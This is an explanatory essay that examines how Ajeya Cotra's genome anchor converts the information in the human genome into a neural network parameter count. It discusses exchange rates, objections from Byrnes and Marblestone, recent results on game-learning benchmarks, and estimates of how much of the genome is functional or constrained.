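# Converting the information in the human genome into a neural network parameter count

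## The genome anchor and its exchange rate of one parameter per byte

The genome anchor is a hypothesis about how large a transformative AI (TAI) model would have to be, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) as one of six ways to estimate the computation needed to train such a model. Under this hypothesis, the model does roughly as much computation as a human brain but has only about as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes, which is 750 million.

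DNA and neural networks have no unit in common, so comparing them requires an exchange rate. Cotra used one parameter per byte of genome for simplicity, and wrote that a more careful accounting would need corrections she had not made.

### Parameters, FLOP, bits and base pairs

A neural network turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The input supplies some of the numbers in these calculations. The others, called parameters, belong to the network and stay the same from one input to the next. Developers find the parameter values through training rather than choosing them by hand. They run the network on many examples, measure how far off each output was, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the output more accurate. The final parameter values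 store what the network has learned.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one such multiplication or addition. Forecasters measure the computation used in training in total FLOP and write these large totals in powers of ten. For example, 1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, about the number of FLOP used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Smaller factors are fractions of an OOM, so doubling a number raises it by 0.3 OOM and multiplying it by eight raises it by 0.9 OOM.

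Information is measured in bits, each of which can record which of two possibilities holds. Eight bits make a byte, though this is a convention of computer engineering, and some earlier machines used bytes of other sizes.

DNA stores information as a sequence of base pairs, each of which has one of four values (A, C, G or T). Two bits can represent four values (00, 01, 10 and 11), so each base pair takes two bits and four base pairs fill a byte. A single copy of the human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Estimates of the length differ slightly. Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?* uses 3.1 billion base pairs, or 6.2 billion bits, while a programmer answering the question *how much storage would be required to store a human genome* quotes a Wikipedia figure of 2.9 billion base pairs and 725 megabytes. These estimates differ by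 about 0.03 OOM, which is negligible in a forecast whose inputs are uncertain by factors of ten.

### What Cotra was trying to forecast

Cotra asked in which year an AI developer could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. She meant a single trained model whose effect, once many copies were running, would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. In a 2021 interview with the AI risk podcaster Daniel Filan, she described the same idea in economic terms, with growth becoming ten times faster so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25.

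She split the question in two. The first part was affordability: how fast computation gets cheaper, how much developers will pay for it, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount they need. The second was how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. She had no trend to extend for the second part because nobody had trained such a model. She took the human brain as evidence that one was possible, and asked how much computation had gone into producing the brain.

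There are several ways to answer that question. One is to count the computation a brain does as a child grows up, and another is to count what all animal brains did over the course of evolution. The genome anchor and the three neural network anchors instead start with an estimate of the model's size and speed and work out the training from there. The neural network anchors differ only in horizon length, Cotra's term for how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Her median estimates and the weights she gave them were as follows:

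| Anchor | Median training cost (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six are too low.

Both halves together gave a median date of about 2050, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Cotra released the work as a draft and warned in the announcement post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that many inputs were not well pinned down.

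The forecast date now looks too late. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% Cotra had expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, found in March that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January were already much too conservative. The error Alexander identifies is in the estimate of when training becomes affordable, so it doesn't affect the conversion from genome size to parameter count.

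### The anchor's inputs

Cotra measured the computation needed to run a model in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, even if that is only a thousandth of a second by the clock. She estimated that a transformative model would need about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She explained to Filan that the model might not need all of the brain's abilities, which could lower the requirement by an order of magnitude, but that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than evolved ones, for a net increase of one order of magnitude.

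The model's size, about 7.5e8 parameters, came from the genome. The intuition is that evolution searched through genomes, which are compact and code for large brains, rather than through possible brains directly. Cotra thought human researchers might be able to compete with evolution by doing something similar.

Cotra spread her estimate of the horizon length between 1 and 32 subjective years, with equal probability for equal ratios (2 to 4 years is as likely as 4 to 8), for an average of about 5 years. The long horizon follows from the analogy with evolution, where a genome's success depends on whether the animal reproduces, which takes years to find out. She assumed that a transformative model would need some ability that evolution selected for in this slow way, such as learning new skills from little experience. Using these inputs and a scaling law in which the number of training examples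 rises with the number of parameters, she arrived at a median of about 3e33 FLOP.

The genome anchor differs from the long-horizon neural network anchor in its parameter count. For the neural network anchors, Cotra based the count on the networks of her time, which typically performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per input. She assumed that a transformative model would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP per second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She centred her distribution on about 3e14, a little below the number of synapses in the human brain.

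The genome anchor keeps the same running speed with 400,000 times fewer parameters (5.6 OOM), so each parameter would have to account for some 13 million operations per subjective second. Cotra gave the hypothesis only 10%, largely because developers in 2020 did not build networks like that. "We don't make models like that," she told Filan, adding that the attempts she had looked into, where a training process searches for the design of a second network, did not seem to have worked very well. She placed the genome anchor conceptually halfway between the lifetime anchor, where engineers can simply write down the rules by which a baby's brain develops and learns, and the evolution anchor, where they have to repeat evolution's whole search for those rules. Under the genome anchor, they still have to search, but can do it about as efficiently as ordinary training searches for a network's parameters.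 Cotra offered two readings of what the 7.5e8 parameters would be, and was sceptical of both.

### Bytes and bits

The conversion turns 7.5e8 bytes into 7.5e8 parameters, so the exchange rate is one parameter per byte, or eight genomic bits per parameter. A rate of one parameter per bit would give 6e9 parameters, which is eight times as many, or 0.9 OOM more. The two rates are easy to confuse because both fit the claim that a model needs as many parameters as there is information in the genome.

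Biology and machine learning give little reason to prefer the byte. A byte holds four base pairs, a grouping that cells don't use. Cells translate genes into protein three letters at a time, and one parameter per three letters (six bits) would give a count of 1e9. In 2020, developers mostly trained networks with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, which are two or four bytes each.

The unit of bytes came from Cotra's source. She took the figure of 750 megabytes from Wikipedia, and people measure computer files in megabytes. If she had started from the equivalent 6 gigabits, the same reasoning ("as many parameters as the genome has units of information") could just as well have led her to 6e9 parameters.

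Cotra had the impression that the size of the genome is "not very uncertain" and that information in the genome is a much less fraught idea than the computing power of the brain, but she said she had not looked into the question closely. She centred her distribution on 7.5e8 parameters "for simplicity" instead of thinking through how to shift it, and allowed about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side, from 750,000 parameters to 750 billion. She took that width from her estimate of how much larger or smaller than the brain a transformative model might be, not from genetics, and treated the number of bytes itself as fixed.

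In a footnote she wrote that a more careful estimate would probably have to consider how architectures designed by humans compare with the genome, and what fraction of the genome concerns the relevant features of brain development. These two corrections would probably change the parameter count in opposite directions. The count falls if only part of the genome bears on the brain, because there is less information to convert, but it rises if engineers are less efficient than evolution and need more parameters to get the same effect from the same amount of information.

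Cotra corrected for clumsiness when she estimated running speed, and the net adjustment raised that estimate by one order of magnitude. The same adjustment to the genome would have given 7.5e9 parameters, close to the 6e9 of the one-parameter-per-bit version. So one could defend a figure of that size without believing that a parameter corresponds to one bit of DNA.

There is a further oddity in using the raw length of the genome, which is that it hardly varies among placental mammals. A mouse has about as many base pairs as a human, so at one parameter per byte a mouse also comes to 7.5e8 parameters. Cotra turned this into an argument against the anchor. She supposed a model that runs at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, far slower than a human brain, and that trains on one example per parameter, with each example lasting a subjective hour. The cost is

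1e11 × 3,600 × 7.5e8 = 2.7e23 FLOP,

which she priced at $2.25 million. If so little money could buy a model that learns new video games about as well as a person does, she reasoned, somebody should have trained one by 2020, and nobody had. An ordinary neural network for the same job would have cost about $200 million on her estimate, so its absence was less surprising.

This argument does not depend much on the exchange rate. One parameter per bit gives eight times as many parameters, which require eight times as many examples, and the cost rises to $18 million. That is still less than a tenth of the cost of the ordinary network.

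### A formula for the conversion

Two quantities decide how many parameters a genome is worth. Let B be the number of genomic bits one counts, and b the number of bits that one parameter stands for. The implied parameter count P is then

P = B / b.

Cotra's anchor is the case where B = 6e9 and b = 8, which gives 7.5e8. To see how far another choice would move the count, divide the new P by 7.5e8 and take the logarithm to base ten, which turns factors into orders of magnitude:

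shift in OOM = log10(B / 6e9) − log10(b / 8).

A positive shift means more parameters than Cotra assumed. The second term is subtracted because when each parameter carries more information, it takes fewer parameters to carry a given amount.

Suppose that a parameter stands for 16 bits, perhaps because developers often store parameters as 16-bit numbers, and that every base pair still counts. Then P = 6e9 / 16 = 3.75e8. The first logarithm is zero, the second is log10(2) = 0.3, and the count falls by 0.3 OOM. Now suppose that a parameter stands for only one bit. Then P = 6e9, the second logarithm is log10(1/8) = −0.9, and the count rises by 0.9 OOM. With B held at 6e9, some other rates work out like this:

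| Bits per parameter (b) | DNA per parameter | Implied parameter count (P) | Shift (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 base pairs | 1.9e8 | −0.6 |
| 16 | 8 base pairs | 3.75e8 | −0.3 |
| 8 (Cotra's rate) | 4 base pairs | 7.5e8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 base pair | 3e9 | +0.6 |
| 1 | half a base pair | 6e9 | +0.9 |

The count changes by a factor of 32, or 1.5 OOM, from the top row to the bottom, well within the 3 OOM that Cotra allowed on each side.

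Changes to B can add to a change in b or offset it. For instance, counting only a tenth of the genome lowers B to 6e8 bits. At eight bits per parameter, P is then 7.5e7, an order of magnitude below Cotra's figure, but at one bit per parameter it is 6e8, only 0.1 OOM below her figure.

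## What the parameters are supposed to correspond to

Converting genomic bits into parameters assumes that a genome and a set of parameters do comparable jobs. A genome might resemble a trained network, with the parameters (or weights) corresponding to DNA. It might resemble a generator, a small set of numbers from which a computer produces the weights of a much larger network, roughly as a body grows a brain by following its genes. Or it might resemble what engineers decide before training begins, including the learning algorithm, the network's layout (its architecture) and its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers or how far each training step moves the weights.

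Each choice also implies a counterpart for synapses, the adjustable connections between neurons, and for a lifetime of experience:

| Genome | Synapses | One lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The model's temporary memory while it runs | One training example |
| Weights of a generator | The weights it produces | One trial of the resulting network |
| Learning algorithm and hyperparameters | Trained weights | One whole training run |

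The genome is too small to list the strength of every synapse in a human brain. It holds 6e9 bits, and the brain has at least 1e14 synapses, so there are at most 0.00006 bits per synapse.

The choice affects the meaning of b, the number of bits per parameter. Training sets the weights of a network or a generator, so researchers can measure how much information each weight holds. But they write learning algorithms by hand, so converting a genome into one would give lines of code or a few dozen settings rather than a parameter count.

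### Evolution's search and Cotra's two readings

The saving in trials that Cotra hoped researchers could copy from evolution comes from the genome's small size. The number of trials needed may depend on how many values have to be set, and evolution had to set a few billion bits instead of a hundred trillion connection strengths.

Cotra read the hypothesis in two ways. On the literal reading, researchers could take two to five years to design an architecture that runs at brain-like speed with only about 7.5e8 parameters. Some existing programs do a lot of computation with few learned numbers. Her example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which learned from master games how much to value factors such as king safety.

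On the other reading, researchers train an ordinary network of perhaps 3e14 parameters, and the genome only limits how many of the training examples have to be long. Cotra imagines an agent that has a complicated body and earns a reward only by moving left for 10,000 steps. The agent needs many examples to learn to move at all, but these can be short. It then needs only a few long examples to learn to keep going left, because that rule is simple. Similarly, the small size of the genome may be a hint that there is little to learn over periods of years.

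Her scaling law gives a sense of the proportions. The number of examples rises with the parameter count to the power 0.8, so the share of long examples would be

(7.5e8 / 3e14)^0.8 ≈ 3e-5,

or about one in 30,000. Those few would still account for nearly all the cost. An example that lasts five subjective years costs about 160 million times as much as a one-second example, so the long ones would together cost some 5,000 times as much as all the rest.

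On this reading, 7.5e8 describes how much long-horizon skill there is to learn, measured in ordinary parameters, and b should be the number of bits an ordinary trained parameter holds. Nobody has to build a network of that size. On the literal reading, b is the number of bits each parameter holds in an architecture that does not exist yet, so measurements on today's networks are only a rough guide to it.

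### Doubts about a small architecture

Cotra found the literal reading the less plausible of the two, partly because it requires millions of operations per parameter, compared with the usual 1 to 100. Ordinary networks need many parameters because their designers assume very little about the problem and let training find the structure. A designer who removes all but a millionth of the parameters has to supply much of that structure by hand. This is closer to conventional programming, and she thought it would take much more specific knowledge than researchers had.

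Cotra also argued that developers would probably have already adopted an architecture that got impressive results from so few parameters if it were easy to find, because it would have saved them a lot of computation. To make the literal reading true, they would have to work out how the genome codes for a brain and imitate it, or invent something just as effective without that understanding. Such an architecture could still exist, but Cotra was asking what researchers could do with 2020 methods, and the difficulty of finding it is enough to answer that question.

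Even with the right architecture, training might fail to find good values for its parameters. The standard method relies on gradients, which measure how a small change to each parameter would affect the output. Cotra noted that gradients might be unusable in such an architecture, or that the search might be less direct. The number of examples needed would then probably grow faster with the parameter count than it does for ordinary networks, and a low count would no longer guarantee that training takes little compute.

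### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist, objected to the comparison itself when Cotra circulated her draft. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What an adult can do depends on a lifetime of learning as well as on the genome.
2. A trained network's weights contain nearly everything that its abilities depend on, because almost all of its learning happens in training.
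3. The weights therefore match an adult's synapses, which reflect both inheritance and experience.
4. The genome matches what is in place before learning starts, namely the hyperparameters and the learning algorithm.
5. One lifetime, about a billion seconds of continuous learning, matches one complete training run.

Under the genome anchor, a lifetime instead corresponds to a single episode within training, like one play of an Atari game. Byrnes thought this confused a short test with a long process that involves a lot of learning. He thought the right comparison was somewhere between the two, but much closer to matching parameters with synapses.

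If he is right, the compute needed to develop a transformative model is the compute for one training run multiplied by the number of runs it takes to find good hyperparameters. Byrnes guessed 10 to 100 runs, and said he had no particular basis for the number. He reasoned that developers work out most settings on small models, and he believed that OpenAI had trained the full-size GPT-3 only once. Another participant replied that this would add only one or two orders of magnitude to the lifetime anchor, and estimated by eye that it would move the median date to about 2035. Multiplying Cotra's lifetime median of 1e28 FLOP by 10 to 100 gives 1e29 to 1e30 FLOP, which is 3.5 to 4.5 orders of magnitude below her genome median. Changing the rate from one parameter per byte to one per bit increases the parameter count by only 0.9 orders of magnitude.

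David Roodman had drawn the same distinction in an April 2020 review, which *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes. He proposed a single model with two levels of training. Parameter training corresponds to an animal's maturation, while hyperparameter training corresponds to evolution and to the way researchers explore designs. Each full run of parameter training counts as one step of hyperparameter training.

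One reply to Byrnes was that adding the lifetime anchor (1e28) to the genome anchor (3e33) barely changes the result. This answers the worry that the genome anchor leaves out the compute used in lifetime learning, but not his main point, that the genome is the wrong thing to match with the weights.

Another participant questioned whether a genome means much on its own, since dinosaur DNA would probably be useless in an ostrich. The same person then suggested, in reply, that most of the information is probably in the DNA, because a single type of womb can express all the genetic variation in a species. Byrnes thought this argument didn't prove much, because most of the information could be the same in every human. But he couldn't see how a womb would pass on instructions about which neurons to connect, and he noted that some very premature babies turn out neurologically normal.

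A defender of the anchor should dispute the second premise. Cotra expected a transformative model to rely on meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model that can then learn new skills by itself. The weights of such a model would need to contain only a good way of learning, not everything it will ever know. Byrnes considered a version of this in which the weights correspond to the genome and the model's running memory corresponds to the synapses. He doubted that it would work with typical networks, because their weights usually outnumber the values in their running memory. With 7.5e8 weights and 1e14 synapses, the memory would have to be about 130,000 times larger than the weights.

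Byrnes developed his view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), which separates an inner algorithm (the brain, or a trained game-playing program) from the outer algorithm that edits it. He expects a human-level AI to be a learning algorithm, and he presumes that people will write it themselves, without an automated search like evolution's, because people invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm so far. One critic complained that Byrnes had ignored the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake hand-built designs. Byrnes still thinks the size of the genome matters, as a limit on the complexity of the algorithm that researchers have to figure out.

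### Reward functions in the genome

Adam Marblestone, the head of Convergent Research and a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, extends Byrnes's ideas in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He suspects that a large part of the brain's genetic instructions goes into reward functions, the rules that score what happens and thereby set a learner's goals. Following Byrnes, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem needs only a compact algorithm and a repetitive layout, while the steering subsystem contains many specific reflexes and rewards that evolution shaped one by one.

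Marblestone uses the fear of spiders as an example. An innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark skitters towards them. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch using concepts the cortex has learned, and after a while the word "spider" is enough to trigger the flinch. The genome only has to specify the flinch and a way of learning to predict it, which takes far less information than a list of everything a person should fear.

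As evidence, he cites surveys of cell types in the mouse brain, which found far more varied and specialised neurons in the steering regions than in the cortex. Circuits that work without learning need distinct cell types because their neurons must recognise each other chemically. However, the surveys didn't measure how much DNA each cell type requires. When Patel asked how many DNA letters go into each part, Marblestone said he didn't know.

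On this view, much of the brain-related genome corresponds to code that engineers write. Patel observed that a reward function can be a single line of Python, so a thousand of them would take up little space. Some rewards do correspond to parameters, because developers also train reward models, networks that score another network's output. But those parameters are part of the training process, and we could infer little from them about the size of the finished model.

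### The mouse calculation

Cotra's empirical reason to doubt both readings was the mouse calculation. It implied that a model that learns new video games should have cost only $2.25 million to train, yet nobody had built one by 2020. (At her own price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the cost is $2.7 million.) She set the model's speed at a tenth of her estimate for a mouse brain because she thought a brain between a bee's and a mouse's would be enough.

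Her comparison with a $200 million ordinary network, which would have 3e9 parameters, mixes two assumptions about data. For the ordinary network she used her scaling law, 1,700 × P^0.8 examples, which comes to about 22 per parameter. For the genome version she assumed one per parameter. If both follow the scaling law, the gap mostly disappears:

| Version | Parameters | Examples per parameter | Training FLOP | Price |
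|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome, Cotra's assumption | 7.5e8 | 1 | 2.7e23 | $2.7 million |
| Genome, scaling law | 7.5e8 | 28 | 7.7e24 | $77 million |
| Ordinary network, scaling law | 3e9 | 22 | 2.3e25 | $230 million |
| One parameter per bit, scaling law | 6e9 | 19 | 4.1e25 | $410 million |

Unsurprisingly, nobody in 2020 had spent $77 million on a model that learns video games. The conversion rate from genome information to parameters also matters more under the scaling law than under Cotra's assumption, because at one parameter per bit the genome version costs more than the ordinary network.

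Another weakness of the calculation is that a model this small is barely genome-like. At 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 7.5e8 parameters, each parameter takes part in about 130 operations per subjective second, which is within the range Cotra gave for ordinary networks. The genome anchor's distinctive claim is that a human-sized model could have 400,000 times fewer parameters than an ordinary network that uses the same FLOP per subjective second, but at the size of this test the difference is a factor of four.

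### Models that now learn new games

Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. People could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026. Human testers tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes each, which is close to the "several subjective minutes" in Cotra's argument.

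By September the gap had closed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory) and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. In a run with those features, it took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, again with the second harness.

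Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the memory features for the higher result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same large effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But these settings only let a model keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long session. They don't supply the rules of the game, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would struggle too. A better reason for caution is that the games are short, predictable and closed-ended, as ARC Prize acknowledges, so high scores are weak evidence of skills that take months to learn.

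Open models give a better idea of the size required, because their parameter counts are public. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56% with a model of 176 billion parameters, about 235 times the genome anchor's 7.5e8. He removed some of those parameters and compressed others so the system could run on a single graphics card. The top three open entries that ARC Prize (2026) rewarded in June used models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, around 40 times the anchor's figure. All of these counts are within the three orders of magnitude that Cotra allowed above the anchor.

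Training compute is harder to estimate. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If developers used 20 trillion tokens, training took about 3e24 FLOP for the 27-billion-parameter model and at most 2e25 for the 176-billion-parameter model, or less if only some of the larger model's parameters were active for each token. These figures are 12 to 80 times Cotra's estimate for the genome version, and 2e25 is close to her estimate for an ordinary network. But these models also learned to write code and acquired a great deal of general knowledge, so their size and training compute are upper limits on what learning new games requires.

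These results weaken Cotra's test. The lack of a game-learning model in 2020 could have meant that the task needed too many parameters, or that nobody yet knew how to train for it. The speed of progress in 2026 makes the second explanation more likely than it seemed. But the results don't show that 7.5e8 parameters would be enough, since every successful model here is much larger.

Much smaller networks have succeeded only at easier tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won an award from ARC Prize, has about 7 million parameters and refines its answer by running repeatedly. It solves about 45% of ARC-AGI-1, an older set of static puzzles, but only 8% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that got a similar score after being trained from scratch for an hour and a half. This network learns by changing its weights on the puzzles' worked examples,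 so its learning happens in a training run, as in Byrnes's comparison.

The large models do learn within a session, but they acquire far less information that way, relative to their weights, than the genome anchor requires. Frieder's agent records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and some reusable scripts in files it can consult later, without training its weights on the games it is tested on. Those files are tiny compared with 176 billion weights, whereas a model with 7.5e8 weights and as many synapses as a brain would have to acquire nearly all of its information while running.

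## How many bits of the genome should be counted

Cotra's figure of 6e9 bits is the most information that a sequence as long as the human genome could hold. Evolution has almost certainly put less than that into the genome. Cotra's footnote on missing corrections mentions the share of the genome that concerns brain development, but there are other reasons to lower the count. Long stretches of DNA are repetitive, most of the sequence seems to make no difference to the organism, and even in the parts that matter many letters are free to vary.

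### From base pairs to bits

According to UC Santa Cruz (2022), about 8% of the human genome was missing from the sequence for more than 20 years, until an international consortium published a complete version that added nearly 200 million base pairs. The total is now about 3.1 billion base pairs, or 6.2e9 bits, which is only 0.01 OOM more than Cotra's figure.

Each base pair needs only two bits, so the genome's 3 billion base pairs take up 750 megabytes. Some people put the genome at 3 gigabytes because they count a whole byte per base pair, which is how much space a text file usually uses for each letter. At one parameter per byte, this mistake would quadruple the parameter count from 7.5e8 to 3e9 (an increase of 0.6 OOM).

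Most human cells also carry two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, but including the second set adds less than 1% to the count instead of doubling it to 12.4e9 bits. The two sets differ at only about one position in a thousand, so the first set and a list of 3.1 million differences are enough to reconstruct the second. Each entry needs about 13 bits to record where the difference is and which letter to put there, so the list takes 4e7 bits and changes the count by 0.003 OOM.

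### Lossless compression

A computer can store a predictable sequence in fewer bits. If a model assigns the actual next base a probability of one half, recording that base takes one bit instead of two. *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* describes small language models, trained on DNA from many species, that compress the complete human genome to 1.47 bits per base. This result ranked fourth in a public benchmark, so the best programs do somewhat better. At that rate, the whole genome takes 4.6e9 bits, 0.12 OOM below Cotra's figure.

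Even this small figure overstates the saving, because decompressing the file also requires the model. A network of this type has about 85 million parameters, which take up 1.4e9 bits at 16 bits each, nearly as many as the 1.6e9 bits the compression saves.

Compressed size also differs slightly from the quantity relevant to the anchor. It measures how many bits it takes to reproduce the sequence exactly, including places where a different letter would have worked just as well. A long run of random letters doesn't compress at all, even if deleting it would have no effect on the organism. So a better compressor could lower the count further and still include a lot of information that evolution never selected.

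### The functional share

ENCODE, an international project that catalogues what the parts of the genome do, detected biochemical activity in about 80% of the genome. Such activity includes a cell copying a stretch of DNA into RNA, or a protein attaching to it. Counting only this 80% gives 5e9 bits, 0.1 OOM below Cotra's figure.

Evolutionary biologists get a much lower share by looking for purifying selection, in which harmful mutations disappear because their carriers leave fewer descendants. Sequence under this kind of selection is called constrained, and it changes more slowly than it would by chance. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) measures constraint using insertions and deletions, which are mutations that add or remove letters. Where DNA has no function, these mutations accumulate at random, and the distances between them follow a predictable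 pattern. The paper compares pairs of mammals and finds far more long stretches without insertions or deletions than the pattern predicts. It uses the excess to estimate how much sequence selection has protected.

The estimate of how much DNA is constrained depends on which species are compared. Humans and mice share about 69 million constrained base pairs, and humans and horses about 111 million. Such a difference would be expected if DNA gains and loses function over time, because a comparison can detect only sequence that has been functional in both lineages. Rands and colleagues extrapolated to the present and concluded that 8.2% of the human genome is under constraint (range 7.1 to 9.2%).

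The Zoonomia project later compared far more species. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) aligned the genomes of 240 species and scored how much each position varied, using ancient repeats (leftover copies of mobile DNA that presumably have no function) as a baseline. They found that at least 332 million base pairs, or 10.7% of the human genome, vary less than expected by chance. They could individually identify 101 million of these, or 3.3% of the genome, at a strict statistical threshold, and only a fifth of those are in protein-coding sequence.

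| What to count | Share of genome | B (bits) | P at 8 bits per parameter | Shift (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every base pair | 100% | 6.2e9 | 7.8e8 | 0.0 |
| Biochemically active | 80% | 5.0e9 | 6.2e8 | −0.1 |
| Candidate regulatory elements | 20.3% | 1.3e9 | 1.6e8 | −0.7 |
| Constrained across 240 mammals | 10.7% | 6.6e8 | 8.3e7 | −1.0 |
| Constrained against insertions and deletions | 8.2% | 5.1e8 | 6.4e7 | −1.1 |
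| Constrained positions, strict threshold | 3.3% | 2.0e8 | 2.5e7 | −1.5 |

The 80% and 8% figures are compatible because a cell can copy a stretch of DNA, or a protein can bind to it, without affecting survival. Rands and colleagues doubt, for instance, that introns (the parts of a gene's RNA copy that the cell cuts out before making a protein) count as functional just because the cell copies them.

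The biochemical total also depends on which experiments people run and where they set the cutoff. ENCODE keeps a list of candidate regulatory elements, short stretches of DNA that appear to control nearby genes. The list had 926,535 entries when Christmas and colleagues used it. *DNAMotifTokenizer* (2025) counts 2.35 million, which cover a fifth of the genome. An even looser criterion includes any sequence that matches a pattern some regulatory protein is known to attach to. 60% of the genome meets this criterion, but many of the matches must be accidental, because patterns a few letters long often occur by chance in a sequence of 3 billion letters.

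Constraint is the better measure for the genome anchor. The argument for using the genome was that evolution had to search for only a few billion bits, and it didn't have to search for the right letter at positions where any of the four would work. One tenth of the genome is a convenient round figure between the two main estimates. That is 6e8 bits, or 7.5e7 parameters at Cotra's rate, which is a tenth of her figure.

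Counting only constrained sequence doesn't remove the odd result that a mouse has about as many parameters as a human. Christmas and colleagues found at least 239 million constrained base pairs in the mouse, which converts to 6e7 parameters, compared with 8.3e7 for the human. They couldn't tell whether this difference is real, because their method detects more constraint in species with more close relatives in the data.

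Measuring constraint across mammals can also miss DNA that became important recently. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of constrained non-coding sequence is gained or lost within about 130 million years of divergence, and that only 2.2% of the human genome has stayed under constraint in both humans and mice since the two lineages split. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* reports regulatory elements under constraint only in primates, and mutations in these elements are rarer in living people than they would be if they were harmless. The estimate of 8.2% allows for these gains and losses by extrapolating to the present, though it assumes that the total amount of functional sequence has stayed constant.

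### Why a constrained base may hold less than two bits

Counting a tenth of the genome as 6e8 bits assumes that selection fully determines every letter in that tenth. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) defines information in a way that allows for partial control. If a species evolved many times under the same conditions, a position where selection produced the same letter every time would hold two bits, and a position without selection, where all four letters came up equally often, would hold none.

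Most constrained positions probably lie somewhere between. Suppose that one letter comes up in 70% of the runs and each of the others in 10%. The information is

0.7 × log2(0.7 / 0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × log2(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.64 bits,

less than a third of the maximum, even though selection clearly prefers one letter.

The genetic code leaves some of this freedom in every gene. Three letters can form 64 combinations, but these have only 21 meanings (20 amino acids and "stop"). Choosing one of 21 takes 4.4 bits, so protein-coding DNA needs at most about 1.5 bits per base. For some amino acids, the third letter can change without altering the protein. Christmas and colleagues found significant constraint at only 18.5% of such positions, compared with 74.1% of those where every change of letter alters the protein. Regulatory DNA also has some freedom, because a protein may attach to several similar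 sequences and the exact location may not matter much.

The method of Rands and colleagues is especially likely to include loosely specified letters, because selection can remove insertions and deletions from a stretch of DNA whose length matters even when many of its letters can change freely. If their 8.2% holds 1.5 bits per base, B is 3.8e8 and the shift is −1.2 OOM. At one bit per base, B is 2.5e8 and the shift is −1.4 OOM.

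### The brain's share

Much of the functional genome is involved in other organs or in basic functions that every cell carries out. There is no accepted estimate of how much of it affects the brain.

Counting the genes that are active in brain tissue suggests that the brain's share of the genome is large, since well over half of human genes are active there. But this count includes genes that an AI model doesn't need, such as those that neurons, like liver cells, use to burn sugar, repair DNA and build membranes. Even some genes that matter only in the brain help to control breathing or hunger, which a transformative model wouldn't need to do.

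Gene activity is also a poor way to estimate the brain's share of regulatory DNA, which makes up much of the constrained sequence. A gene may be active in every organ while one of its regulatory sequences works only in the developing cortex. That sequence should count toward the brain's share, but counting active genes would miss the distinction between it and the gene's other regulatory sequences.

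Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at only 1 to 2% of positions, yet the human brain is about three times as large, so the instructions for a human brain might seem to fit into a small part of the genome. Two percent of 6e9 bits is 1.2e8 bits, or 1.5e7 parameters, which would put the count 1.7 OOM below Cotra's.

That figure is the size of an edit to an existing brain. A chimpanzee needs instructions for growing neurons, connecting them, seeing and learning, and nearly all of these are in the DNA it shares with humans. A developer starting from scratch would need the shared instructions too. The figure is also too high for the edit itself, because most of the differences between the species have no effect on the brain or anything else.

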